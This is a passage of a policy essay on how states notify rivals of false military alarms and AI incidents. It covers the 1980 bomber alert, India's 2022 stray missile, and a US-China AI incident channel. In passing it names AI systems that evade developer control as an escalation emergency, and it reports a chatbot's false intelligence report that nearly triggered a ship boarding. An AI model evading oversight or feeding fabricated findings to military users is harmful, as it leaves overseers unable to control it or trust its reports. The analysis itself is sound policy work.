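The alarms of 1979 and 1980 show that an event can meet one part of the test without meeting the other. The falling rocket body that a West Coast radar reported in October 1979 was plainly an unidentified object, but no forces moved in response and it probably created little risk. On 3 June 1980 bomber crews started their engines, but the missile warnings came from a faulty circuit and no sensor had detected an object. "Interference" might cover a fault in communications equipment, though the word seems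 to refer to jamming or sabotage. On a strict reading, article 3 did not cover the June 1980 alarm, even though it was the more dangerous of the two.

A commander who sees an unidentified missile is supposed to notify the government he suspects of launching it, and if the missile is real, his message reveals how early he detected it. Once he has established that the alarm is false, most of the risk has passed, and arguably the duty to notify has too. Article 3 therefore matters mainly in the minutes when he is unsure and a notice amounts to asking "Is this yours?" That question could still be useful. Moscow could have answered it at once after the Soviet training launch of March 1980, whose destination American sensors misjudged.

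Little is known about how often either side has used article 3. The published accounts of the 1979 and 1980 alarms describe no American notice under it, and Brezhnev's protest in November 1979 suggests that Washington had not reassured him first. But governments keep most such messages secret, so the lack of published notices is weak evidence that none were sent.

Advance notice of launches has become routine. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, and in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of strategic ballistic missile launches. The practice probably took hold because nobody has to judge the risk of war before sending a notice. But a notice helps only if it reaches the radar operators, and Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995 apparently did not.

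### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan. Most accounts identify it as a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. Pakistan's air force tracked it for about seven minutes, until it came down near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged some property but killed nobody.

Pakistan's military spokesman described the flight at a press conference the next evening and asked India to explain. India's defence ministry made its first public statement on 11 March, two days after the launch. It blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the accident "deeply regrettable" and ordered an inquiry.

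Pakistan did not fire back. It summoned an Indian diplomat, demanded a joint investigation and asked why India had not informed it immediately. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile for a strike but held back because something about the flight looked wrong, and that India had not used the hotline between senior army commanders. Neither government has confirmed this in full. In August, India dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedures. Pakistan rejected the Indian inquiry as inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint one.

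The launch was real, and no AI is known to have been involved. The danger was that Pakistani officers would mistake one stray missile for the start of an attack. Two agreements came close to requiring India to notify Pakistan. The 2005 agreement covers planned ballistic missile tests, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile and its launch was unplanned. The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, and this missile was not carrying one. A threshold based on what the neighbouring state might see would have covered the launch, because an Indian officer could have applied it as soon as they knew a missile was flying towards Pakistan.

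India did not have to explain the launch in its first call to Pakistan. It could reasonably say that it needed time to find out what had happened, and that a wrong explanation might have made matters worse. Its first explanation, a technical malfunction, did change when the inquiry blamed the three officers' departures from procedure. But if an officer had called within two minutes to say that the launch was unintended and that no other missile would follow, Pakistan would have had about five minutes to compare the claim with its radar picture, which showed a single missile.

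### Autonomous systems that meet at sea or in the air

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The 1972 agreement barred ships from aiming their weapons at each other in simulated attacks, among other things. It also required the two navies to exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review how it was working.

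Horowitz and Scharre wanted similar rules of behaviour for autonomous vehicles. The crew of a warship can improvise when a foreign vessel behaves oddly, or ask by radio what it is doing. An uncrewed boat has only the responses its designers gave it, so states would have to agree on the rules in advance and build them into the software.

An annual review could also help both sides learn from near-misses. Suppose one state's patrol drone misclassifies another's fishing vessel as an attack boat, turns to block it, and misses it by 30 metres. The fishing crew have a video of the manoeuvre, the drone's operators have a log of the label that caused it, and both are needed to explain the event well. The operators would not want to reveal what makes their classifier apply that label, because the other side could then provoke the drone on purpose. They could still discuss what both sides saw and promise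 a correction without describing the software.

The American and Chinese armed forces already hold meetings where such cases could be raised. They held maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how well each side had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington two weeks earlier. Neither forum would naturally cover warning software in a command post, where an error may have no effect that a foreign sailor or pilot can see.

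### Eight criteria for international escalation

Civilian researchers have developed a more detailed test for when an AI incident needs an international response. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) chose eight criteria from 27 candidates and arranged them in a flowchart. The last column of the table below applies these criteria to a hypothetical false attack warning that sends bomber crews to their aircraft.

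| Criterion | What the assessor asks | The false attack warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI involvement | Did an AI system help to cause the event? | May take days to establish |
| Scope | Do the rules exclude this field? | Excluded wherever the rules leave out military use |
| Immediate escalation | Is it on a short list of emergencies? | Not by name |
| Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent events? | Unknown without other units' records |
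| Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it? | Little or none |
| Spread across borders | Could the effects reach other countries? | Yes, if a rival sees the crews and reacts |
| Irreversibility | Could harm follow that nobody can undo? | Yes, if the reaction leads to a war |
| Near-miss | Does the event warn of serious harm to come? | Yes |

The assessor first asks about AI involvement and scope. If the event passes those questions, the assessor immediately escalates emergencies such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a system that has evaded its developer's control. For all other events, the assessor considers the severity of the harm. If the severity is below the threshold, the assessor then asks about borders and irreversibility.

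The framework covers military events in principle but hardly in practice, because each jurisdiction decides the scope, and the case of Israel's targeting systems failed on scope. Of the nine other test incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and two to no action. One alert concerned a clear near-miss in which security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found about 1.5 million access tokens. An alert gives other countries information or technical support but does not mobilise them.

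Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their flowchart because assessors can rarely determine it early and don't need it to decide on escalation. They cite the international health rules, which apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Ignoring intent makes sense for a disease, which doctors must contain either way, but works badly for a stray missile, because the neighbouring state mainly wants to know whether anyone meant to fire it. The flowchart is therefore better suited to organising help and learning from errors than to calming a rival.

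Its pattern criterion could still be useful to armed forces. It groups minor incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model or dataset, within a set period. If two allies bought the same classifier and each had five false tracks from it in a month, neither might see a problem, but someone with all ten reports could compare the inputs. The criterion would probably be less useful between rivals, who are less likely to buy the same classifier or to disclose that they had.

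### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a line of this kind for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes the two governments' statements after a summit in September. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement used "AI incidents" instead. Both governments also announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits.

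Neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. "Serious" is no more exact than "substantial" or "significant" in the American rules and bills.

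Specialists interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the US broadcaster VOA, expect different triggers for a report. The China analyst Paul Triolo suggests an autonomous AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which would leave out near-misses. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should quickly hear of an incident affecting nuclear command. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, reports that it is unsettled who decides whether an event is a serious threat, and that China wants neither side to set the notification threshold alone.

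The next exchange in the dialogue was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the date as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in a Chinese business outlet, still described it as due that month. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, but this was not the scheduled exchange. So by 24 November the exchange had apparently not taken place, and neither government had described the incident channel as working.

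Huxiu also relays a CNN report about a near-miss that would be hard to classify under any definition. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict with Iran, an intelligence analyst at a US special operations command reportedly used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report, found it unreliable and stopped the operation. CNN cited four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the incident.

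If the account is right, the incident is the closest a language model's error is known to have come to causing an armed clash between two nuclear powers. It would be reportable inside the US military under the response test because forces had moved. Whether Washington should have called Beijing depends on what the ship's crew could see. If the aircraft turned back beyond the horizon, a call would have revealed an embarrassing mistake to a government that had noticed nothing. If they circled the ship, Chinese officers might have been deciding how to respond, and a call would have been urgent.

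Huxiu treats this episode as the direct cause of the channel, mainly because the talks began two days after CNN's story appeared, though it concedes that neither government has linked the two. The timing is weak evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported that American officials were already discussing an emergency channel in May because they were alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model and its skill at cyberattacks.

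### Promises of human control

Governments have found it easier to agree that people must stay in charge than on what to report. Xi and President Biden agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check it. The Chinese account of the meeting is more cautious, mentioning human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

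The Chinese government wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024. A year later it adopted another on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which calls for human control over these systems. The United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against the second resolution. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and neither resolution requires states to notify each other of false alarms.

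Human control would not remove the need for such notices. People were in charge when SAC's crews started their engines in 1980, and people ordered the boarding of the Chinese ship, but both times they acted on false information from a machine.

### Secrets, lies and claims that nobody can check

A state that admits an error may show its rival how to cause it again. If the Pentagon told Beijing that its classifier mistakes a certain kind of falling rocket stage for a warhead, the Chinese military could build decoys that resemble it. Triolo thinks the US-China channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. The risk is small when a report is meant only to calm the other state, because the caller can leave out the cause. It is serious when the report is meant to help others learn from the error, and it may be reason enough to withhold details about the sensors and software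 behind nuclear warning. A state can repair those systems itself, and knowing that the repair worked would make a rival almost as safe as knowing the details.

Suspicion of motives also makes learning harder. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI risks, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as a nearly theoretical concern and turned to US export controls, four participants told the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. They would probably see an American request for details of Chinese warning errors the same way.

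The more serious objection is that an attacker could lie. A government might fire one missile to test a rival's defences and call it an accident, or ready its bombers and blame a false alarm. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, raises a similar problem. If AI agents broke into American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

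How much a false-alarm message should reassure another state depends on how likely an attacker would be to send the same message. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state sees its rival's bombers start their engines and puts the chance of an attack at 50%. The rival then calls to say that it was responding to a false alarm. If governments that have had a false alarm make this call 80% of the time, and governments planning an attack make it 20% of the time as a trick, the estimate falls to 20%. If governments planning an attack would also call 80% of the time, the estimate stays at 50%.

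Suppose the rival also shuts down the engines where satellites can see it. An attacker would rarely do that, because it would delay the strike. If only 2% of attackers would both call and stand down, compared with the same 80% of innocent governments, the estimated chance of an attack falls to about 2.4%. A notice is therefore most useful when the sender pairs it with something the recipient can check for itself. This is also a reason not to send excuses too freely, since each "accident" that later looks deliberate makes the next honest call less credible.

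A state's claim about what caused an accident is harder to check than a claim about hardware such as an engine. Pakistan could see where the missile had landed but not why it had left India, so it asked for a joint investigation. AI makes causes even harder to check, because an honest state may need weeks to learn why its software made an error, and a dishonest one could blame the software for an order that a person gave. Opening the logs to foreign inspectors would help, but few armed forces would allow it. In practice, a rival will have to judge such a claim by whether the same error happens again.

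A channel for reporting near-misses also works only if the other state answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Regular test messages between duty officers, like those that keep the US-Russian links in use, would make the channel less dependent on whether ministers are willing to talk.

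A government can tell another state about a near-miss quickly only if the near-miss is first reported quickly at home. Triolo notes that both governments would have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Even for civilian systems, few countries have done this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which leaves out military uses, examined 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses in fewer than 30% of them. In the armed forces, internal reports have to arrive within minutes. If an analyst's report of a false track takes three days to leave her unit, her government cannot explain to another government that night why the bombers started their engines.
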